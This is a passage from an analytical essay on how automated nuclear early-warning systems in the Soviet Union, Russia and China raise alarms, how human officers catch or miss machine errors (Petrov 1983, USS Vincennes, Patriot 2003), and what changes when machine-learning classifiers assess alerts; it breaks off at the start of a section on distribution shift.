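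Odom was not satisfied with Brown's reassurances either. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, in June 1980, he urged Brzezinski to appoint an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted the review to help the administration answer its critics. Beyond better computers, he proposed making the command system strong enough to survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

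## How automatic are the Russian and Chinese systems?

Soviet engineers were particularly proud that computers, not people, assessed the data from their warning satellites, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022). Pavel Podvig, who runs the project, is the main public source on the Soviet system. By his account, machines handled much of the process of raising an alarm, but the Soviet Union did not plan to launch its missiles in response to an alarm alone.

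Geography is a large part of the reason. American radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska could give up to 20 minutes' warning of missiles from the north, as Podvig wrote in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994). The Soviet Union had no radars beyond its own territory, so the curve of the Earth hid an incoming ICBM until about 10 minutes before impact. Satellites could detect the launch some 20 minutes earlier, but a leader who wanted radar confirmation still had to wait until those last 10 minutes.

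### The Soviet alert chain

The fullest recent description comes from Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. An older one is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that he edited. It relies mainly on Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the command system. Together they give this sequence for an alarm from the satellites:

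| Place | What machines did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serpukhov-15, the satellite control center near Moscow | Processed the satellite data, decided whether it showed a launch and raised the alarm | Checked the equipment and the satellite's picture, then reported their view |
| Command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defense Forces | Passed certain alarms on without waiting | Assessed the alarm |
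| Central command post of the General Staff | Showed the size of the attack and the predicted impact areas on senior officers' terminals | Validated the alarm and contacted the leaders |
| The country's leaders | Linked them by a secure network | Decided whether to ready the forces and, later, whether to launch |

Officers would normally have to confirm an alarm before it reached the highest levels. But according to the 2001 chapter, the system might send the alarm there automatically if the number of apparent launches exceeded a secret threshold. Officers would still assess the alarm, but only after their superiors had received it.

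The computer also sorted alarms by size. Photographs of a newer command center in the Russian Far East show an operator's terminal with three categories: "single target", "group of targets" and "massive launch" (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2012). A separate indicator, probably for interference, may signal that the reading is unreliable.

The two accounts differ on how the leaders are alerted. In the 2001 chapter, the satellite signal itself would activate the leaders' communications network in a surprise attack. In Podvig's later version, a duty officer at the General Staff contacts the leaders after validating the alarm. If the older account is right, the head of state could be summoned automatically, a step that American procedure left to officers.

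### What a launch order required

In peacetime, the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which connected the channels that would carry the order to the missiles. Podvig believes that the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff all had to be on the call, and that the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

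The preliminary command did not launch any weapons, so leaders could issue it on weaker evidence than a launch would need. It protected the command system, much as starting engines protected the American bombers.

Sources disagree about what had to happen next. According to the 2001 chapter, the leader could order a launch only after the warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. The signal normally required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them. Radar data alone could be enough, but then the criteria were probably stricter and the radars had to track the targets for longer. To strike first, the leader and the defense minister would have had to order staff to generate the signal by hand. The chapter described launch on warning as the main Soviet option.

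Gennady Khromov, who had worked on strategic weapons for the Soviet government's Military Industrial Commission, corrected this in handwritten notes on a copy of the book. Podvig published the notes in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019). According to Khromov, leaders would use the minutes between the warning and the first impacts to prepare, but they could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The term in the book that American readers took to mean launch on warning meant launching while an attack was under way, after some warheads had landed. Even that option was recent, and the Soviet Union began hardening its missiles for it in the early 1980s. Its main plan was to absorb the attack and retaliate with what survived.

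Khromov's version is more convincing. He had inside knowledge, Podvig could not recall any archival document that contradicted him, and in Yarynich's later book the General Staff also waits for explosions. But the rule seems to have been a procedure rather than a physical lock. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch based on warning data alone, once the leaders had sent the preliminary command.

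### 26 September 1983

The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface. They looked past the edge of the planet, so a rising missile would appear against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellites at that angle, which should have dimmed it.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, one of these satellites, Cosmos 1382, was almost in line with the sun and the American missile silos around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. *False alarm, nuclear danger* suggests that clouds above the silos, high enough that little air lay in the way, reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the Soviet investigators' reported conclusion that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

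The computer reported one missile launch. Over the next few minutes it reported four more, and the warning changed from a launch to a "missile attack". If the reconstruction is right, light reflecting off different clouds caused all five reports, but the software counted each one as a separate missile.

The alarm went automatically to the command center of the early-warning army and, Podvig concludes, apparently to the General Staff. At Serpukhov-15, the crew under Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the army command center that he considered the alarm false.

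He later explained that he had not expected a surprise attack, even in a tense year, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. The military had formally accepted it only in December 1982.

Petrov's interviews and other people's accounts differ on several points:

- **Whether he held back the alert.** Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Petrov refused to pass it to his superiors. If the computer had already sent it, as Podvig believes, Petrov could only add his opinion. *False alarm, nuclear danger* notes that the General Staff seems to have been calling him for more information.
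- **What the operators watching the picture contributed.** PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) found that in some interviews he said he was forbidden to use their information. In others, their failure to see a launch helped him decide.
- **Whether there was a red button.** Petrov described one under a sealed metal cap, with no wires attached. Vasily Lata, a retired general whom PIR Center consulted, says there was never any such button at Serpukhov-15.
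- **Why he left the army.** Petrov variously mentioned his wife's health, an incomplete logbook and investigators who wanted a scapegoat. PIR Center says the army discharged him for revealing the incident. That is hard to believe, because he left in the 1980s and PIR Center itself traces the first public account to another officer's interview in 1993.

PIR Center calls the night of Petrov's alarm "an ordinary routine moment" and says that his duty was to report the alarm, not analyse it. Lata adds that the satellites were still on trial and not yet connected to the command system, but Podvig's 1994 article dates that connection to 1982. The Soviet leadership also appointed a high-level commission to investigate, which it would hardly have done for a routine event.

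Petrov's judgement was right, but it probably did not prevent a war by itself. At least three command centers stood above his, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. He is more certain than the evidence allows, because no public records show what the officers at those centers thought that night. Podvig also writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. If none of the centers had recognised the error, the most drastic likely response was the preliminary command, after which the leaders would have waited for explosions and detected none.

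The following year, the Soviet Union began keeping a warning satellite over a fixed point in the Atlantic. It could view the American silos from a second angle, so a single reflection was much less likely to cause a false alarm on both satellites.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than any rocket previously launched from the site, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a path towards the North Pole. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

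According to Forden, the rocket looked to radar technicians like a missile launched from an American submarine to blind Russia's radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, possibly just before a larger attack. He writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to military leaders.

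Podvig doubts that Yeltsin did. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that the next day he was merely shown how the terminal worked. The first news report was also unreliable. Interfax announced that Russian defenses had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

Even if Yeltsin did use the briefcase, he and the military could at most have sent the preliminary command at that stage, and there is no account of them doing so. Forden's evidence also weakens his claim. He is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no attack, because the satellites were monitoring the American silos around the clock. Most of those satellites could not detect a submarine launch, so they could not rule out the single missile the technicians may have feared. But they could show that no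 mass attack from the silos was following it.

The alarm was avoidable. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

### Where the high threshold was

The builders of the Soviet system needed it to detect only a large attack, so it was less of a hair trigger than Podvig's phrase "almost automatic" suggests. They chose not to have the first satellites detect submarine launches, because those missiles alone could not destroy the Soviet strategic forces. The Soviet Union accepted that it might miss a few launches, which in effect set a high threshold for action.

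The computer at Serpukhov-15 did not apply that threshold. It classified five launches as a "missile attack", and Petrov judged that five were too few. The high threshold was therefore much more a part of Soviet strategy and of what officers had learned to expect than of the software.

A high count also does not protect against a false alarm that looks like a mass attack. On 13 January 1978, while showing the system to a visiting Communist Party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the operational computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated attack from China appeared at every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, staff were using the path of an American missile for calibration, and the system treated it as real. Podvig notes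 that neither error activated the launch procedure.

Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles in 1983 if sunlight had produced hundreds of false launch detections instead of five. The number of detections would then no longer have given Petrov a reason to doubt the warning. Khromov's rule would still have protected against the error, because reflected sunlight cannot cause an explosion on Soviet soil.

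Soviet officers also ignored machines at times. In the mid-1970s, a fault automatically sent about 30 missile force command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as a mistake. The incident is reassuring about false orders, but it does not show how many centers would have obeyed a real one.

### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions was risky because the first warheads might kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. One Soviet response was Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Its central components are command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. According to the 2001 chapter, missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their local crews.

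The crew of a reserve command post could start this process only if three conditions were met. The leaders had to have authorised it beforehand, probably when they sent the preliminary command. Sensors had to have detected nuclear explosions on national territory, for example by their seismic waves. The post also had to have lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, also describes a timer that would shut the system down if the link to the General Staff stayed open and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack.

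Under the original plan, Perimeter, once switched on, would have launched its rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop. The Soviet Union rejected this version, partly because it might be impossible to stop. Podvig writes that Soviet documents show the system never operated in that mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. It is unknown how much freedom the crew has to refuse once the conditions are met.

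It is also unclear how much of the sensor network ever existed. Russian Defense Policy, a blog that follows the Russian military, notes that General Viktor Yesin described the command rockets but not the sensors. According to other accounts, designers considered automatic sensors but never added them.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. After an ambiguous warning, leaders could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Explosions at home are far easier to confirm than launches on the other side of the world. He told Thompson (2009) that the purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". The argument is sound only if leaders trust Perimeter enough to wait, and if the sensors and crew don't misidentify some other disaster as an attack. It has since reappeared in proposals for an American automatic response.

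Perimeter still appears to be in service. A 2026 post listed in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Blog archive* is titled "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away".

### Russia in 2025 and 2026

Russia's published doctrine now leaves room for launch on warning. The 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons after it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies. In 2024, the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. The text does not require the attacking weapons to be nuclear.

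Global Zero's *A Closer Look At Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* interprets the 2020 text as confirming a launch-on-warning posture. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, wrote that there was "absolutely no reason" to think current strategies had discarded the option. Podvig agrees that the option exists but doubts that it is the main plan. Russia may have published the language to make attackers less certain of success, and its radars are still too close to home to give leaders much time. Nobody outside the Russian command can settle whether launch on warning is the main plan. If Russia no longer waits for nuclear explosions before it launches, it has given up the strongest known protection against a false alarm.

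Russia's system still raises the alarm automatically. In 2021, the Russian defense ministry released a video of a simulated American launch, apparently filmed at Serpukhov-15. According to The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System*, a ground center assesses how reliable the satellite data are, and then the system issues an automated warning: "Attention. Launch. First echelon." (The satellites are the first echelon and the radars the second.) In the video, operators then categorize the object and check whether the launch is real. The ministry boasted that the system was one of the first to detect missile attacks in "fully automatic mode".

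Russia's early-warning satellites are in poor condition. Russia had lost all its older ones by February 2015, and it launched the first of a new type, Tundra, that November. Outsiders can estimate how many work by tracking their orbits, because only a working satellite regularly corrects its drift. On that evidence, four were working in January 2024 and three in March 2025, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025). The same project's *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) reported that by December perhaps only one, Cosmos-2552, was still working.

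Days later, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project revised this estimate on its *Early warning* page, which says that four satellites may have been operational in January 2026, including one that the project had counted as out of service the previous March. The number is therefore probably between one and four, and the full design calls for ten. Four satellites could watch every likely launch area continuously, but not reliably.

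Russia's radars are in much better shape than its satellites. As of 2026, modern Voronezh radars operate at eight sites, from Kaliningrad on the Baltic to Mishelevka in Siberia. A few Soviet-era radars remain in use, and another Voronezh is under construction at Olenegorsk, near the radar that detected the Norwegian rocket. With few satellites, Russia would depend mainly on radars for warning and would often have only one kind of sensor. A state that relied on launch on warning could hardly accept that for long, which gives some support to Podvig's view that Russia does not rely on it.

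### China's move towards launch on warning

China is moving towards the posture that the Soviet Union rejected. In its annual report of 23 December 2025, the Pentagon judges that China "probably made progress" in 2024 on what it calls an early warning counterstrike capability, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The Pentagon compares this capability to launch on warning and expects China to keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade.

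According to the report, as summarised by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM launch within about 90 seconds, and an alert follows within three to four minutes. If everything worked, Chinese leaders could then have more than 20 minutes before an ICBM from the United States arrived, but much less time if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

China has probably also loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel ICBMs, which crews can fire quickly. The Pentagon says these missiles are "very likely intended to support" the counterstrike, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center, a skill the Heritage Foundation says the counterstrike requires. China also launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025.

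These are American intelligence judgements, and China has not confirmed them. The Edge Singapore reported that foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian, asked about the loaded silos, did not address the details and accused Washington of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own nuclear forces. The evidence for the hardware and the exercises is stronger than the evidence for a launch-on-warning policy. Silos and satellites give China the means to launch on warning, but they do not show that its leaders have adopted that policy.

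Almost nothing is known about how automatic the Chinese system is. An alert within four minutes implies that software does most of the detection and sorting, but no public source gives the thresholds, identifies the officers who must confirm an alert, or describes any step comparable to the Soviet preliminary command. No Chinese false alarm is publicly known either, which may reflect secrecy more than reliability. The Soviet satellites produced their most serious known false alarm within a year of entering service. If Richter and Tom are right that China probably does not require confirmation from a second kind of sensor, a similar error in China would face one fewer check.

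## Can the people on duty catch a machine's error in time?

Many governments have responded to worries about automated warning by promising, in some form, to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must approve what the machine proposes. But Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what "in the loop" means. An officer who sees only the computer's assessment and has a minute to approve it would satisfy most versions of the promise.

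To catch a machine's error, an officer needs information that didn't pass through the faulty part of the machine, enough time to examine it, authority to stop whatever the machine has started, and a willingness to disbelieve the display. An officer may have some of these and lack others. In June 1980, American officers could compare the false missile counts with direct satellite data, but bomber crews had already gone to their aircraft under a standing rule. In 1983, Petrov was willing to disbelieve his computer, but it had apparently already passed on the alarm.

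### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias leads people to act on a wrong output or fail to act because the system gave no alert. In missile warning, that would mean accepting a false alarm or overlooking an attack that the system missed.

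In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had no aid. When the aid told its users to do something wrong, they did it 65 per cent of the time, although their gauges were correct.

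Alarm fatigue is the opposite error, in which people stop responding to an alarm that has often been wrong. The DEW Line's operators stopped responding to their low-altitude radar in this way. In laboratory work by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in 1995, most participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. When a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy when checking takes little effort and missing a real event would do serious harm.

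Making the machine more accurate reduces alarm fatigue but may increase automation bias. Sorkin and Woods warned that too many alarms weaken the human check. A research review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, which suggests that an alarm that is almost never wrong also weakens the check.

### The experiments closest to military warning

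*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

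In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, and then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The measure of background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who had got none right.

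Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points on average. The description had more effect on people who already trusted AI. People with below-average trust mostly relied on their general opinion of the technology.

These effects are modest. The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so many people who switched were correcting an error. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about who does so wrongly.

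In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

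Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also behaved roughly as a sensible user would. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

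Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. I wouldn't rely on that result. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the number of easier rounds in which the AI should have given any advice (about 524 and 1,560). If the totals include all those rounds, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

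The cadets' lower rate of wrong deference is better supported, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, did much better than the public in the practice rounds, and took the test three years later. They also weren't warning officers on a night shift. Even though the evidence against the AI was easy to see, the cadets followed bad advice about one time in twelve.

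### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missile control. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

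Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately. Its recorded data show a plane that was climbing steadily, transmitting a civilian identification code, and flying at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots when the ship fired its missiles. But the display made the climb hard to see. The large screens showed the aircraft's position, course and speed, while its altitude appeared only as a number on a smaller readout that didn't show whether it was rising or falling. The crew had also labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", as they did with aircraft leaving Iran.

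One operator then reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew looked in an airline timetable for the flight, which had left 27 minutes late, and missed it. Someone told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane might be commercial, but in the final minutes crew members called out that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

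Aegis could fire automatically in some modes, but for this launch Rogers had to turn a key to release the missiles, and his officers then had to launch them from their consoles. Without those actions, the airliner would have flown on. Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and the aircraft had not answered the radio warnings.

The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Once the crew had heard "F-14", they interpreted later information to fit that expectation, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The report found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information his crew gave him and recommended changes to how Aegis displayed altitude.

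Kahn and colleagues go too far when they cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Someone could have worked out from Aegis's data that the plane was civilian, but the system didn't give the crew that conclusion to reject. The crew misread correct data, and an automatic classifier that gave proper weight to the climb and the civilian code might have saved the passengers.

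The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was following the same aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle. But Rogers was the senior officer and Carlson had little time to challenge him, so Carlson's judgement had no effect.

### The Patriot losses, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that used automated settings by default.

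The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path met preset criteria. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found these criteria too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though programmers could have limited them to the threat from Iraq. The system also got no reply to its identification query, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed.

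The crew had to choose to launch, so holding fire would have saved the plane. But they thought a missile was heading for them, and they had about one minute to decide. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had covered little about how to recognise a false alarm. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

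On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command found that Patriot operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, gives a more detailed account in *Army of None* (2018). The battery was by then keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution. Its display showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, perhaps because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic firing mode, so readying the launchers started the engagement, and the missiles hit the Hornet.

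If Scharre's account is right, a human was in the loop in the sense that nothing could fire without a human order, but the person who gave the order had not decided to fire. The crew would have had to take the system out of automatic mode to decide for themselves whether to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had planned for. But in Iraq, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each attack. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The panel wanted operators to have more control.

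### Slovic and Lin on a leader's blind spots

Even if the people on duty check an alert perfectly, someone must still decide how to respond. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in October by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people nominally remain in charge. They expect AI to overwhelm leaders with information, some of it false or lacking context, when human judgement is already unreliable.

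Their main example of unreliable judgement is "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike that would end it sooner, with no more American troops killed. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill 2 million.

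When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, most of it for the smaller strike, which looked moderate by comparison. The participants had accurate casualty estimates throughout, so Slovic and Lin conclude that better information alone can't make leaders give those deaths their proper weight.

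The experiment supports that conclusion more strongly than it supports their warning about AI. It involved no AI, no deadline and no national leaders, and participants considered starting a nuclear attack, not responding to one. But it does suggest that whoever prepares the options, human or machine, can influence the choice without saying anything false. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic about the technology, but its title also attributes the danger to people.

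In the spring of 2026, an American analyst used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN investigation reposted in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The analyst reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials looked into the report and discovered the mistake only when military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. People checking a missile warning would have far less time, because a missile crosses the Arctic much faster than a ship crosses a sea.

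### When a human check adds protection

The arithmetic for a second sensor also applies to a person who confirms an alert. If an officer confirms 99 per cent of real attacks but also 90 per cent of false alarms, a confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.1.

Adding people, like adding sensors, helps only if they can make different mistakes, so a second post with its own sensor feed helps more than several extra officers watching the same display.

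Whether officers see the raw data or the computer's classification first probably matters as well. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) warns that nuclear power safety reviewers who routinely see an AI's output before forming their own judgement gradually come to review differently and find this hard to notice. An officer who had to record an assessment of the raw data before seeing the computer's classification would be less exposed to this effect, but a crew with one minute doesn't have time to do that.

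The American officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had no strong reason to expect an attack. The Vincennes crew were already in a battle, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was heading for them, so both readily believed the threat was real. A nuclear crisis would put warning officers in much the same position as these crews. Officers would therefore probably be worst at catching a false alarm during a crisis, when it would be most dangerous.

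## What changes when machine learning classifies the alert?

After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, investigators could identify the faulty criteria because programmers had written them down. Anyone with access could read them and argue that they were too broad.

Engineers train a classifier by giving a program many labelled examples, such as recordings of missile launches and of sunlit clouds. The program adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so the trained classifier contains no written rule for telling a launch from a cloud. It gives each new event a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a person chooses the cut-off above which the event counts as a threat.

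People can still read and dispute that cut-off. But the boundary between a missile and a cloud now depends on all the internal numbers together, so nobody can point to the part that is too broad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, notes that even experts often can't fully explain why an AI system produced a particular output. Investigators could still examine a classifier indirectly, by checking its training examples or by changing details of the Tornado's track and seeing how the score changes.

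Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software that is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Mishra and Reiner associate these qualities with deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output. But a trained classifier is usually deterministic too, once its parameters are fixed. The harder problem is predicting how it will classify an input that nobody has tested.

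### What a score of 0.99 means

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 99 per cent of the events it scores at 0.99 turn out to be attacks. Engineers check this on recordings they kept out of the training data. The result holds only for events that resemble those recordings and occur in similar proportions.

The mixture alone can make a large difference. Engineers often train on roughly equal numbers of each category, because a program that rarely encounters one category can do well by never predicting it. Attacks are then far more common in the training data than in life, and the score needs a correction:

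real odds of attack = odds implied by the score × (odds of attack among real events / odds of attack in the training data)

A score of 0.99 implies odds of 99 to 1 that an event is an attack. If half the training examples were attacks, but only one in 1,000 events that reach the classifier is, the real chance is about 9 per cent. If one in a million is an attack, the chance is about 0.01 per cent.

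Designers who know roughly how rare attacks are can correct for an unrealistic mix of attacks and other events in the training data, but it is harder to correct for a classifier that has learned the wrong pattern for an attack.

### Thousands of launches and no nuclear attack

Early-warning satellites have recorded thousands of missile tests and space launches, but never a nuclear attack. A missile has the same engines in an attack as in a test, so recordings of tests can train a classifier to recognise a missile and estimate its type. They are much less useful for teaching it to decide whether a launch is part of an attack, or to recognise hundreds of launches while an enemy is jamming the sensors. Some data on real attacks comes from conventional ones. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, mentions Israel's repeated interceptions of Houthi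 missiles in space. But those were regional attacks, and an all-out strike on the United States would look very different.

The missing data also limit what testing can prove. If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. For example, 3,000 harmless launches without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. Testers cannot set a similar limit on the rate of missed nuclear attacks, because they have no real attacks to test the classifier on.

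Training examples of a nuclear attack have to come from simulations. Engineers understand rocket exhaust and missile flight well, so they can probably simulate those realistically, but they have to guess the enemy's plan. A classifier trained on these simulations would learn its designers' idea of an attack. The false data of 9 November 1979 came from a simulated war that matched the expected pattern of an all-out strike. A classifier trained on similar exercises, and given the same data as the officers' screens, might well have rated it more likely to be an attack than data from a real one.

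If all the attacks in the training data are simulated and all the harmless events are real, the program may learn to detect simulations instead of attacks, perhaps because the simulated background noise is slightly too clean. It would then pass tests that used simulated attacks but could miss a real one. Engineers can also simulate harmless events, or insert simulated missiles into real recordings, but they could never be sure they had removed every clue that distinguishes simulated attacks from real ones.

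Like machine classifiers, human officers have no experience of a real nuclear attack. Petrov rejected the 1983 alarm partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The most capable models of late 2026 can also reason this way and write down their reasons. The lack of data therefore doesn't show that a machine would judge worse than a person, but it does prevent anyone from measuring how often either would miss a real attack. People can mistake a numerical score for such a measurement.

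Participants in the federation's workshop concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, reliable data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. Deciding whether an attack is under way meets all three conditions. The workshop report still lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, apparently because older software already combines the data there, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 make that label hard to accept.

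### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

AI systems often perform worse when real conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem the workshop report calls distribution shift. If the early data from the Soviet satellites contained no example of the alignment that caused the 1983 alarm, a trained classifier might have failed as the existing software did.

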